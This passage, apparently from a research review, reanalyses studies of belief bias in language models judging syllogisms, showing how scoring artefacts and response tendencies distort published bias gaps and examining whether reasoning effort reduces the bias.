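The researchers wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each. One replaced the categories with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", another swapped the order of the premises, and the third did both. Each model judged all 160 arguments under four prompts and three temperature settings, which control how randomly it chooses words. The models gave 26,880 verdicts in total. At the two settings with randomness, the software ran each question up to ten times, stopping after five if the answers all agreed, and took the majority verdict.

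Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.6% right, while Meta's Llama 3.2 1B got 51.9%, close to what guessing would give. Six models scored above 95%.

The study measures belief bias as accuracy on items where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on items where they conflict. Twelve of the 14 models had a positive gap, and the average was 10.8 points. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had gaps of only 0.8 and 1.4 points, while Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model, had a gap of 31.6 points. On their own, these results look like good evidence that training models to reason removes most of the bias.

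One reasoning model, Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, does not fit the pattern. Its gap was +28.0 points, with 86.3% correct where logic and belief agree and 58.3% on the conflict items. The ordinary version of the same model, Instruct, had a gap of −7.9 points. If the gap measured belief bias properly, training this model to reason would have added about 36 points of bias.

### Why the gaps are misleading

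The published totals cast doubt on that reading. The set has 76 valid and 84 invalid arguments. Across the whole set, 38 arguments have believable conclusions and 122 do not. Logic and belief agree on 82 items and conflict on 78. Only one division of the items among the four combinations of validity and believability fits all these totals. The researchers counted every nonsense conclusion as unbelievable, so the totals also show which combinations contain the nonsense items.

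| Items | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 18 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Nonsense words | 0 | 38 | 0 | 42 |
| **Total** | **18** | **58** | **20** | **64** |

A model has no beliefs about whether blargs are zimons, but the study counts a valid argument about blargs as a conflict between logic and belief, and an invalid one as agreement. As a result, 78% of the "agreeing" items are invalid and 74% of the "conflict" items are valid.

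A model that answered "invalid" every time would get 64 of the 82 agreeing items right (78.0%) and 20 of the 78 conflict items (25.6%). It would show a gap of +52.4 points without using any beliefs. A model that always answered "valid" would show a gap of −52.4 points. For any model that ignores content completely, the expected gap in points is

0.524 × (% of invalid arguments rejected − % of valid arguments accepted)

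The paper also gives each model's precision and recall, which can be used to calculate both percentages. The Thinking version of Qwen3-Next rejected 99.7% of the invalid arguments but accepted only 42.8% of the valid ones. The formula gives 0.524 × (99.7 − 42.8) = 29.8 points, slightly more than the published gap.

The table does the same for all 14 models. The last column is the published gap minus the gap expected from a model that ignores content.

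| Model | Valid accepted (%) | Invalid rejected (%) | Published gap | Expected gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.2 | 98.0 | +46.9 | +42.9 | +4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 | 90.8 | +31.6 | +23.1 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 42.8 | 99.7 | +28.0 | +29.8 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.9 | 60.9 | +20.8 | +9.9 | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7 | 76.7 | +12.9 | +13.6 | −0.7 |
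| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86.5 | 91.1 | +12.5 | +2.4 | +10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.6 | 99.7 | +7.9 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 94.5 | 97.4 | +7.5 | +1.5 | +6.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.8 | 100 | +1.9 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 100 | +1.4 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.1 | 100 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0 | 100 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 88.9 | 70.7 | −7.9 | −9.5 | +1.6 |
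| Gemma 3 27B | 93.1 | 46.1 | −13.7 | −24.6 | +10.9 |

The last column is a better guide to belief bias than the published gap. If a model accepted believable conclusions 10 points more often than other conclusions, for both valid and invalid arguments, the difference would be about 7 points.

By this measure, neither version of Qwen3-Next shows much belief bias. The published figures allow a direct check on the Thinking version because it accepted almost no invalid arguments. It accepted about 38% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and about 44% of the other valid arguments. It therefore rejected more than half of the valid arguments in both groups, and did so slightly more often when the conclusion was believable.

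Rejecting more than half of all valid arguments is strange for a reasoning model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly all of the same arguments, so an unusual definition of validity probably isn't the cause. Four smaller Qwen3 models tested by Bertolazzi and colleagues accepted at least 87% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions after reasoning.

The scoring may be responsible. When the votes for "valid" and "invalid" tied, the software recorded "invalid". If a long trace hit a length limit before the model gave its verdict, neither side would have any votes, and the software could have recorded that as "invalid" too. The paper gives no count of unreadable answers, so this is a guess.

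The correction changes the results for other models too. Gemma 3 27B accepted more than half of the invalid arguments. After correction for this tendency, its bias towards believable conclusions is among the largest in the table, although its published gap was the most negative, which would suggest the opposite bias.

The seven models that are clearly ordinary chat models (the four Llamas, Gemma, Kimi and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next) have an average difference of 5.9 points. The three that clearly reason before answering (GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Next Thinking) are all within two points of zero. The other four can run with or without reasoning, and the paper doesn't give the setting. The comparison between the two clear groups favours the reasoning models, but they differ from the chat models in developer, size and age as well as in training. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 2.5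 Pro also made so few errors that any bias would barely show.

The 80 arguments with ordinary words would make a much fairer test. Their four cells are nearly equal in size, so a model that always answered "invalid" would show a gap of only 5 points. But the arguments come from just 40 syllogisms, each in two orders, which is a small sample for detecting a mild bias.

### Training or extra text?

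Reasoning models are trained differently from chat models, and they also write far more before they answer. Since step-by-step prompting alone reduces belief bias, the training might help only by making the model write more. Testing this requires comparing a reasoning model with a chat model that reasons at similar length.

The study by Poddar and colleagues can't do this. One of its four prompts told the models to think step by step, but all four required a reply of exactly one word. A chat model that followed that instruction would have written no reasoning, while a reasoning model could still write its trace before the one-word reply.

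The step-by-step instruction made no detectable difference. Of 6,720 paired verdicts, 389 were right only with the plain prompt and 374 only with the step-by-step one. Comparing chat models with reasoning models in this study therefore largely means comparing direct answers with long traces.

The closest published match is *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 models on six sets of reasoning problems. Two pairs of models are useful here. The first is OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary model, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, although they may differ in many other ways. Llama 3.3 70B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B are a closer pair, because DeepSeek built the second from the first. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes how DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into smaller Llama and Qwen models by training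 them to imitate R1's output.

The prompt told every model to consider only logical validity and to explain its reasoning step by step. In the table, the first figure is accuracy on valid arguments that agree with common knowledge, and the second is accuracy on valid arguments that conflict with it. CounterLogic is the researchers' own set of problems in propositional logic, which uses rules such as "if p then q". FOLIO and LogicBench are existing sets of logic problems.

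| Problems | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 95.8 / 65.9 | 98.6 / 97.6 | 97.4 / 76.1 | 89.7 / 89.7 |
| CounterLogic | 83.2 / 84.0 | 86.6 / 82.7 | 64.8 / 58.6 | 83.3 / 81.2 |
| FOLIO | 91.4 / 64.3 | 94.6 / 79.3 | 88.1 / 68.1 | 90.9 / 76.1 |
| LogicBench | 78.4 / 63.8 | 85.9 / 77.2 | 86.4 / 70.7 | 84.3 / 69.0 |

On syllogisms, the gap is 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 1 point for the version trained on R1's outputs. It is 21 points for GPT-4o and zero for o3-mini, although o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on the easy items.

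On the other problems, the reasoning models' advantage is smaller and less consistent. On FOLIO, both reasoning models still have a gap of about 15 points. On LogicBench, o3-mini's gap is the same size as GPT-4o's, and on CounterLogic the distilled model has a slightly larger gap than the original Llama. The FOLIO and LogicBench figures are less reliable, because the researchers had the models themselves decide which conclusions agreed with common knowledge.

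These accuracies cover only valid arguments, so a model could close the gap just by answering "yes" more often. Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model, had a gap of 7.5 points on the syllogisms, much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B's. It accepted 99.2% and 91.7% of the two kinds of valid argument, which could reflect good logic or a tendency to accept any argument. The paper's overall accuracy on syllogisms doesn't show which, because for each of these models it is just the average of the two figures for valid arguments.

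The chat and reasoning models also differed in when they wrote out their reasoning. The prompt's instructions put the "yes" or "no" first and the explanation second. A chat model following that order would answer before explaining, while a reasoning model would finish its trace before answering. The large gaps for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o may therefore be closer to direct-answer results than to results for step-by-step prompting.

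Another experiment by Joishy and colleagues suggests that special training isn't necessary to close the gap. They first asked each model whether the conclusion was factually correct and then, in a second message, gave it the full argument to judge. With the extra question, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 97.5% of the valid syllogisms that conflicted with common knowledge, up from 65.9%, and GPT-4o accepted 99.8%, up from 76.1%. Both did about as well as the distilled model had without the question, or better.

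The trick didn't help every model. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.7% to 76.1% on the same items. Putting both questions in a single message removed the average benefit across the tests. Still, the two larger models evidently could accept these arguments before their training changed, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

The distilled model learned by imitating R1's output, so it is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* finds that this kind of imitation changes the reasoning mechanisms themselves, whereas reinforcement learning mainly changes when the model uses them. The distilled model's low bias might therefore not carry over to a model trained only by reinforcement learning.

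A cleaner experiment would use reinforcement learning to train two copies of one model on the same problems, one to reason before answering and one to answer directly. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* uses training prompts for both conditions, though not to study belief bias. Testing the original model and both copies on all four kinds of syllogism, with any reasoning traces kept to a similar length, would show how much of any improvement came from the training and how much from the extra text. No published study appears to have done this.

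No published test of belief bias appears to cover a model released in 2026. The models tested by Poddar and colleagues, Joishy and colleagues, and Bertolazzi and colleagues all date from 2025 or earlier. On the 160 syllogisms, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro already averaged about one error or fewer per run, so a test of newer models would need harder arguments to reveal any remaining bias.

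## More or less reasoning in the same model

Some reasoning models have an effort setting, and others let users turn thinking on or off or limit the number of tokens. Running the same questions at two settings avoids most of the problems with comparing different models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. The parameters don't change, so the model has the same training and beliefs at both settings. If its verdicts differ, the most likely cause is the reasoning.

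Comparing a model's long traces with its short ones is less reliable, because the model determines when to write more. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how a model's values affect its answers, longer reasoning in Claude Opus 4.7 went with lower bias on eight of nine estimation questions. But most models also wrote more when their first estimate fell on what the paper calls the "bad" side of a threshold, and those estimates also led to lower bias. The first estimate could therefore explain both the length and the lower bias. An effort setting avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses it before the model sees the question.

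The setting still doesn't guarantee how much a model will reason. In the study of six decision biases, Kraishan gave four reasoning models three token limits and recorded the average number of tokens each used.

| Model | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

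Raising the limit made no difference to GPT-5.1, and R1 went over the lowest limit in 79% of its responses. If a model's bias stays the same across such settings, the amount of reasoning may have stayed the same too.

Turning thinking off doesn't guarantee a direct answer either. Lei, Lin and colleagues (*Thinking Inertia*, 2026) tested six models with thinking off or at its lowest level, and had GPT-5.5 check whether the text before each answer contained a step of reasoning. GPT-5.5 found one in about 5% of responses to yes/no questions, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions and nearly 100% of responses to open-ended maths problems.

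### Five thousand valid arguments in Japanese

*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of belief bias at different settings. It uses 5,000 valid syllogisms, written in Japanese, whose conclusions contradict common knowledge. An English example of one of the forms is "All birds are fish. All sparrows are birds. Therefore all sparrows are fish." The topics range from animals and weather to law and emotion. Reviewers first checked a tenth of the problems to give the writers feedback, and later checked the whole set.

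The researchers asked the models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the conclusion followed logically from the premises. They also tested the models on more than 300 belief-conflicting problems from NeuBAROCO, the dataset Ozeki and colleagues had used with GPT-4.

| Model and setting | BIS (%) | NeuBAROCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 99.7 | 91.9 |
| **GPT-5-nano, medium effort** | **98.8** | **91.3** |
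| **GPT-5-nano, minimum effort** | **69.2** | **73.1** |
| **Qwen3-32B, with thinking** | **99.1** | **97.6** |
| **Qwen3-32B, without thinking** | **99.6** | **94.0** |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.6 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 59.5 | 67.7 |
| llm-jp-3.1-13b-instruct4 | 84.7 | 73.7 |
| stockmark-13b | 55.9 | 60.5 |
| llm-jp-3-13b | 34.8 | 36.5 |
| llm-jp-3-13b-instruct3 | 11.1 | 22.5 |
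| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.3 | 78.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2 | 61.1 |

The bold rows show the two models tested at two settings. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, made about 1,540 errors on the 5,000 arguments at minimum effort and 58 at medium effort, the default. On NeuBAROCO, the extra reasoning removed about two thirds of the model's errors.

At minimum effort, GPT-5-nano's accuracy also varied with the topic. Like GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, it did best on arguments about technology and did poorly on those about animals and other living things. At medium effort, the differences between topics nearly disappeared. This pattern is consistent with the subject matter causing the errors, although accuracy has little room to vary between topics when a model gets 99% right.

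### When the right answer is always "yes"

Every argument in the BIS set is valid, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. More reasoning might make GPT-5-nano better at separating logic from belief or just more likely to answer "yes", and the BIS scores would look the same either way.

The content effect depends on accuracy for all four combinations of validity and believability, but BIS covers only valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. It still puts an upper limit on the bias for valid arguments. At medium effort, GPT-5-nano accepted 98.8% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Even if it accepted every valid argument with a believable conclusion, the gap would be only 1.2 points. At minimum effort, the gap could be as large as 30.8 points, or zero if the model accepted both kinds of argument at the same rate.

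The other half of the bias concerns invalid arguments, and the scores don't rule out a large bias there. Invalid arguments can also be harder to judge. When Ozeki and colleagues tested GPT-4 in English without solved examples, it got 85% right when the conclusion followed from the premises and only 50% when the premises neither proved nor contradicted it.

The NeuBAROCO results help a little here. The conclusion follows from the premises in only 254 of the 790 published problems. If Nguyen and colleagues took their 300 or more problems from that set, a model that always said "yes" would have scored at most 85%, and GPT-5-nano scored 91.3%. Claude 3 Opus also fits this reading, because it said "yes" to very few of the BIS arguments but got 61% right on NeuBAROCO.

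However, the published set has only 238 problems labeled as conflicting with common sense, so the researchers must have used another version or a broader definition. The label also covers problems in which only a premise is absurd, so some labeled problems may have believable conclusions.

Extra reasoning could also raise the scores by changing how a model reads the word "some". In logic it means "at least one", but in conversation it often suggests "not all". *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that thinking made most of the tested models read "some", "or" or both more literally. Take the earlier argument that some dogs are cats because all canines are both. If "some" means "some but not all", the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises allow every dog to be a cat. A model that switched to the literal reading would start accepting this argument without becoming less biased. With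 all four cells, this effect would largely cancel out, because it would change verdicts on believable and unbelievable conclusions alike. Its effect on BIS depends on how many of the arguments contain "some".

### Qwen3-32B with its thinking off

Thinking made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B. The model made about 21 errors on BIS without thinking and 44 with it, while its NeuBAROCO score rose by 3.6 points with thinking. Bertolazzi and colleagues had also found that the model showed the same content effect with and without written reasoning.

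The model may be good enough to judge these arguments immediately. But the "without thinking" run may also have contained reasoning. The prompt asked for "yes" or "no" without forbidding an explanation, and some models wrote replies so long that Nguyen and colleagues needed another model to work out the verdict. They do not report how many of Qwen3-32B's replies were this long.

Lei and colleagues found that a model can write out reasoning even with thinking off. They turned multiple-choice exam questions with numerical answers into yes/no questions by proposing an answer and asking whether it was correct. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B still wrote out some reasoning in 37% of its responses. Judging a syllogism also involves checking a proposed conclusion, though without arithmetic, so models judging syllogisms with thinking off may also have written out reasoning in a sizeable share of their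 responses.

If some of GPT-5-nano's minimum-effort replies included an explanation, its true direct-answer score would probably be lower than 69.2%, and the benefit of reasoning would be larger than it looks.

A stricter prompt would help prevent visible reasoning. On ordinary yes/no questions, Lei and colleagues told the models to give the final answer directly without any reasoning, which cut the share of responses with visible reasoning from 5% to 0.1%. Accuracy stayed at around 85%.

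### Retesting GPT-4o's mistakes

GPT-4o has no effort setting, but a prompt can change how much it writes. Nguyen and colleagues took 100 of the roughly 1,020 BIS arguments that GPT-4o had got wrong and retested it on them with five prompts.

| Prompt | What it asked for | Now correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | An informal "yes" or "no" | 3 |
| Basic | The original wording | 5 |
| Polite | The same question, asked courteously | 65 |
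| Focus on logic | A strict judgement, with a warning that logic and belief may conflict | 76 |
| Step by step | A detailed analysis before the answer | 87 |

Retesting only a model's errors can make any new prompt look good, because some of the errors may have been due to chance. But retesting with the basic prompt corrected just 5% of them, so GPT-4o was making the same mistakes consistently.

Step-by-step prompting worked best. If it corrected 87% of all the errors and introduced no new ones, GPT-4o's score would rise from 79.5% to about 97%, close to the reasoning models' scores.

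Much of the improvement didn't require written reasoning. The prompt that focused on logic limited GPT-4o to answering "yes" or "no", and it still corrected 76%. Joishy and colleagues got a similar result by first asking GPT-4o whether the conclusion was factually correct. In both cases, drawing attention to the difference between truth and validity produced most of the improvement that a written analysis could.

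The 65% for the polite prompt is harder to explain. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that courtesy may encourage more careful reasoning. But GPT-4o had failed to say "yes" to any of these arguments, so any wording that made it more agreeable would also raise the score. They didn't try the prompts on invalid arguments, which would have shown whether the model had become more careful or just more agreeable. When they wrote the instructions in English and left the arguments in Japanese, the pattern was similar but the differences between prompts were smaller.

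### When new evidence overturns a "yes"

The test in *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) penalizes a model that keeps answering "yes". It uses belief revision rather than syllogisms, so the model has to revise its conclusions as new facts arrive. One problem of this type starts with the rule that heavy blocks are normally on the table. Block A is heavy, so the model should conclude that it is on the table. The model is then told that block A is an exception to the rule and should withdraw that conclusion.

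DERELAB generates longer conversations of this kind with invented words such as "Kitylu", so the model can't rely on facts from its training. After each new fact, the model says whether the claim in question holds, with "yes", "no" or "unknown" as possible answers. Sadhu and colleagues look at the turns where the model has just answered "yes" and measure confirmation bias as

bias gap = accuracy when the new fact supports the claim − accuracy when it defeats the claim

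Qwen3-32B was tested with thinking on and off. Some conversations used chains of default rules like the one about blocks. Others used inheritance, where members of a category share its properties unless something prevents it. The table also shows how often the model kept its first answer when the correct answer had changed.

| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Bias gap, default rules (points) | 67 | 1 |
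| Bias gap, inheritance (points) | 30 | 7 |
| Kept its first answer, default rules (%) | 48 | 3 |
| Kept its first answer, inheritance (%) | 22 | 0.4 |

Thinking almost eliminated the bias on default rules and greatly reduced it on inheritance. The gap depends on the model's own earlier answers, so the two runs aren't scored on exactly the same turns. The last two rows avoid this problem because they cover only cases in which the correct answer changed. They show an equally large improvement.

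The belief in this experiment is an answer the model gave a moment earlier. In a syllogism, the belief is knowledge from training, which may be harder to set aside. The result shows that reasoning can help this model set aside an earlier answer, but not that it would help the model set aside what it learned in training.

Reasoning also didn't close the gap in every model. GPT-5-mini reasons before answering and accepted 99.7% of the BIS arguments at medium effort, but its gap on default rules was 67 points, the same as Qwen3-32B's without thinking. When a new fact defeated the claim, GPT-5-mini correctly said that the fact weakened the claim 95% of the time, but gave the right verdict on the claim only 20% of the time. It had almost no gap on inheritance, so the failure was specific to default rules.

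### Does the benefit level off?

BIS can't show whether more reasoning keeps helping, because it tested GPT-5-nano at only two levels of reasoning effort and the model was almost perfect at the second. Researchers have varied token budgets on ordering problems, but no published study appears to measure belief bias on syllogisms at three or more levels.

The BIS arguments may be too easy for effort above medium to matter, and a test with harder arguments might show a benefit. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B answered 160 problems that involve finding the best explanation for something. High effort raised its accuracy from 82.5% to 86.3% overall, but from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of the problems that people found hardest. There was no such advantage on the easiest third.

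Studies of other biases suggest that the main change comes from turning reasoning on, and that a larger budget then adds little. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on problems with a practical constraint and on versions with the constraint removed. Each model's bias score varied by at most 0.05 between 256 and 16,384 thinking tokens. Kraishan similarly found no reliable fall in decision biases as models used more tokens. Of the four reasoning models in that study, only Claude Haiku 4.5 varied its reasoning from none to several hundred tokens in response to the limits, and its bias stayed flat.

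### Can longer reasoning bring the bias back?

No published study appears to find that belief bias on syllogisms falls with some reasoning and then rises again with more. The closest result in the BIS data is for Qwen3-32B, whose errors rose from 21 to 44, an increase of less than half a percentage point. The same model improved on NeuBAROCO.

However, writing more did not always help weaker models handle the conflict. Nguyen and colleagues report that the earlier llm-jp models often wrote that an argument clashed with the facts, then kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens without giving a verdict. These models had not learned to finish such an analysis, so their failures are weak evidence about longer reasoning in a model like GPT-5-nano.

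On other tasks, reasoning can strengthen a bias. In the experiment with practical constraints, turning thinking on raised Claude Opus 4.6's bias score from 0.28 to 0.85 and GPT-5.4's from 0.03 to 0.57. The models kept applying the constraint after the researchers had removed it, and none of the four got more than 22% of those problems right.

Reasoning can also reinforce a model's first guess. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a trace in which GPT-OSS-20B moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", although the date was wrong. At higher effort, it recalled or invented details that supported its first answer. A model has less reason to do this with a syllogism, because the premises contain everything it needs. But a model that began by doubting an absurd conclusion could build a case against it in the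 same way.

Models can also reach the right answer and then abandon it, as *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) documents in reasoning traces. The paper finds that traces are more likely to stay wrong than to stay right.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model had to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt full of irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little reasoning but fell to 85–90% with more. In another, the models started from sensible assumptions about what predicts students' grades but relied more on misleading correlations as they reasoned longer. This is almost the reverse of belief bias, since the models would have done better keeping their prior beliefs.

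Their logic puzzles are closer to syllogisms. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, accuracy rose with longer reasoning for several of the nine models and showed no clear trend for most of the others. But when the models chose their own length, the longer of five attempts at the same puzzle were usually less accurate. This second comparison has the same weakness as the one in *Value Leakage*, because a model that makes an early mistake may write more as a result.

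## The errors that remain

When they write out their reasoning, the better models in these studies get more than 95% of syllogisms right. If beliefs still affect their answers, the few remaining errors should cluster on the conflict items. But with so few errors, chance or a faulty answer key can produce a pattern that looks like bias.

### Counting the errors

Bertolazzi and colleagues give the accuracy in each cell but not the number of arguments, which can be worked out from the percentages. For example, 98.67% fits 74 correct answers out of 75, and 60.92% fits 53 out of 87. The test set must have had 75 valid arguments with believable conclusions and 87 with unbelievable ones, and 120 invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 102 with unbelievable ones. These counts also fit the design, since 27 of the 64 premise pairs have a valid conclusion, and the same share of the 384 test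 items is 162, the sum of 75 and 87.

The table shows how many errors each model made after step-by-step prompting. It leaves out Qwen3-4B because the scoring seems to have dropped about a quarter of that model's verdicts on invalid arguments. A few other models are also missing verdicts, and most of those missing verdicts are Gemma3-4B's.

| Model | Valid, believable (75) | Valid, unbelievable (87) | Invalid, believable (120) | Invalid, unbelievable (102) |
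|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 25 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 6 | 13 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0 | 11 | 20 | 11 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **66** | **87** | **31** |

The nine models made 195 errors in total, 153 of them (78%) on conflict items, which make up 54% of the test. The models wrongly rejected 8.5% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, compared with 1.6% of those with believable conclusions. They wrongly accepted 8.1% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 3.4% of those with unbelievable conclusions.

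When answering directly, the same models made 578 errors, 87% of them on conflict items. Written reasoning therefore removed about two thirds of the errors, but the remaining ones still tended to follow belief.

The lean is clearer in some models than in others. In five of the nine (the three Qwen2.5 models, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-32B), the content effect after reasoning is at least three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the other four, it is less than 1.5 times its standard error.

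Qwen3-32B is the most interesting of the five because it is a reasoning model and made only 16 errors. In 11 of them it rejected a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, and in only one did it reject a valid argument with a believable conclusion. If believability made no difference, a gap this large would arise in about 6 tests out of 1,000. Testing nine models makes one such result by chance more likely, but the gap also appeared under the other two wordings of the prompt. The published averages for the three wordings are consistent with 6, 11 and 12 errors on the 87 valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and with 0, 1 and 1 on the 75 with believable conclusions.

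Qwen2.5-32B mostly erred in the other direction. It accepted 16 of the 120 invalid arguments with believable conclusions and none of the 102 with unbelievable ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. On valid arguments, it made 6 errors with one type of conclusion and 1 with the other, which could easily be chance.

Qwen3-14B made 2 errors on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 1 on those with believable ones, so its main run shows nothing about bias. Over all three wordings, the figures fit 15 errors in 261 verdicts against 5 in 225. That is a slight lean towards belief, but the same arguments recur under each wording, so the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. (The paper's main text gives different accuracies for this model, which don't fit whole numbers of arguments. The counts here come from the full table in its appendix.)

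Gemma3-12B has a different problem. It calls too many arguments valid, and the believability of the conclusion makes little difference. It accepted 12 invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10 with unbelievable ones, and rejected only one valid argument.

Even a clear gap between two cells may not be due to believability, because the cells may also differ in logical form. The researchers picked each conclusion at random from those that fitted the item. In their sample items, the invalid argument with a believable conclusion ends in "Some dogs are canines", while the one with an unbelievable conclusion ends in "No dogs are canines". A "some" conclusion claims less than a "no" conclusion, so a careless reasoner might accept it more readily whatever its subject. The paper doesn't break the errors down by logical form, so its tables can't show how much this matters.

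### SemEval-2026 Task 11

If the four cells are the same size, a model has to make at least five errors before it can show a statistically significant bias at the usual 5% threshold. When an unbiased model makes four errors, all four will fall on conflict items one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. With five errors, the chance is one in 32, or about 3%.

This matters for the largest public comparison of systems on syllogisms. SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, ran one on the content effect in January 2026 as its Task 11. The organisers wanted systems that judge whether an argument is valid regardless of whether it agrees with world knowledge. There were four subtasks:

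- judging English syllogisms
- judging English syllogisms padded with irrelevant premises, and picking out the premises that matter
- judging syllogisms in twelve languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu
- judging padded syllogisms in the same twelve languages

The training set had 960 English arguments, divided almost equally among the four cells, and the English test set had 191. The sentences are wordier than the usual "all A are B". One training item begins "Not all canines are aquatic creatures known as fish". Its second premise is that no fish are mammals, and its conclusion is that all canines are mammals. This is true but doesn't follow from the premises, so the correct answer is "invalid".

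The competition's content effect is an average of four gaps in accuracy, all in percentage points. With V and I for valid and invalid, and B and U for believable and unbelievable, it is

CE = ¼ × (|VB − VU| + |IB − IU| + |VB − IB| + |VU − IU|)

The first two gaps compare believable with unbelievable conclusions, and the last two compare valid with invalid arguments. The score uses the absolute value of each gap, so a bias against believable conclusions raises the score as much as a bias towards them, and gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

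Gemma3-12B's content effect depends on how it is measured. After reasoning, the model's accuracy was 98.67% on valid arguments with believable conclusions, 100% on valid arguments with unbelievable ones, 90.00% on invalid arguments with believable ones and 90.10% on invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. On the signed measure that Bertolazzi and colleagues use, the content effect is −0.6 points, which is practically zero. On the competition's measure it is ¼ × (1.33 + 0.10 + 8.67 + 9.90) = 5.0 points, nearly all of which comes from the model's tendency to answer "valid".

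A logic program can score even worse. Akinfaderin and Diallo used a language model to extract the form of each argument and Z3, a program that checks logical formulas without using any knowledge of the world, to judge whether it was valid. The extraction often went wrong, and a valid argument that is extracted incorrectly usually looks invalid, so the system accepted only about half of the valid arguments while rejecting 98% of the invalid ones. Believability changed its accuracy by less than four points, yet its content effect on the competition's scale was 26.3.

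The ranking then combined accuracy and content effect in one score:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

The logarithm makes the score fall steeply as soon as the content effect (CE) rises above zero. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the English leaderboard, in which one entry made four errors (97.91% accuracy) and scored 95.81. Its content effect was only 0.02, presumably because it made one error in each cell. Two other entries made only one error each (99.48% accuracy) but scored 57.68, because a single error lowers the accuracy of just one cell, which gave them a content effect of 1.06.

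Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, got exactly this result from a strong general-purpose model. They compared its answers with those of a smaller model they had trained on syllogisms with abstract placeholders instead of real categories. Changing one answer on which the two models disagreed brought accuracy to 100%, the content effect to zero and the score from 57.68 to 100. That one error had lowered the score by 42 points, even though a single error can't be evidence of belief bias.

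### The content effect of an unbiased model

Because the competition's measure ignores the direction of each gap, an unbiased model will nearly always have a content effect above zero. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, a team from Charles University in Prague calculates how large that effect should be. They assume that the model has the same chance *a* of being right on any argument and that the test has *N* arguments in each cell.

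1. The number of correct answers in a cell follows a binomial distribution. The measured accuracy, in percentage points, therefore averages 100a and has a variance of 100² × a(1 − a)/N.
2. The gap between two cells averages zero, because the model is equally good at both. Its variance is twice that of one cell, so its standard deviation is 100 × √(2a(1 − a)/N).
3. With enough arguments, the gap is roughly normally distributed. The absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation.
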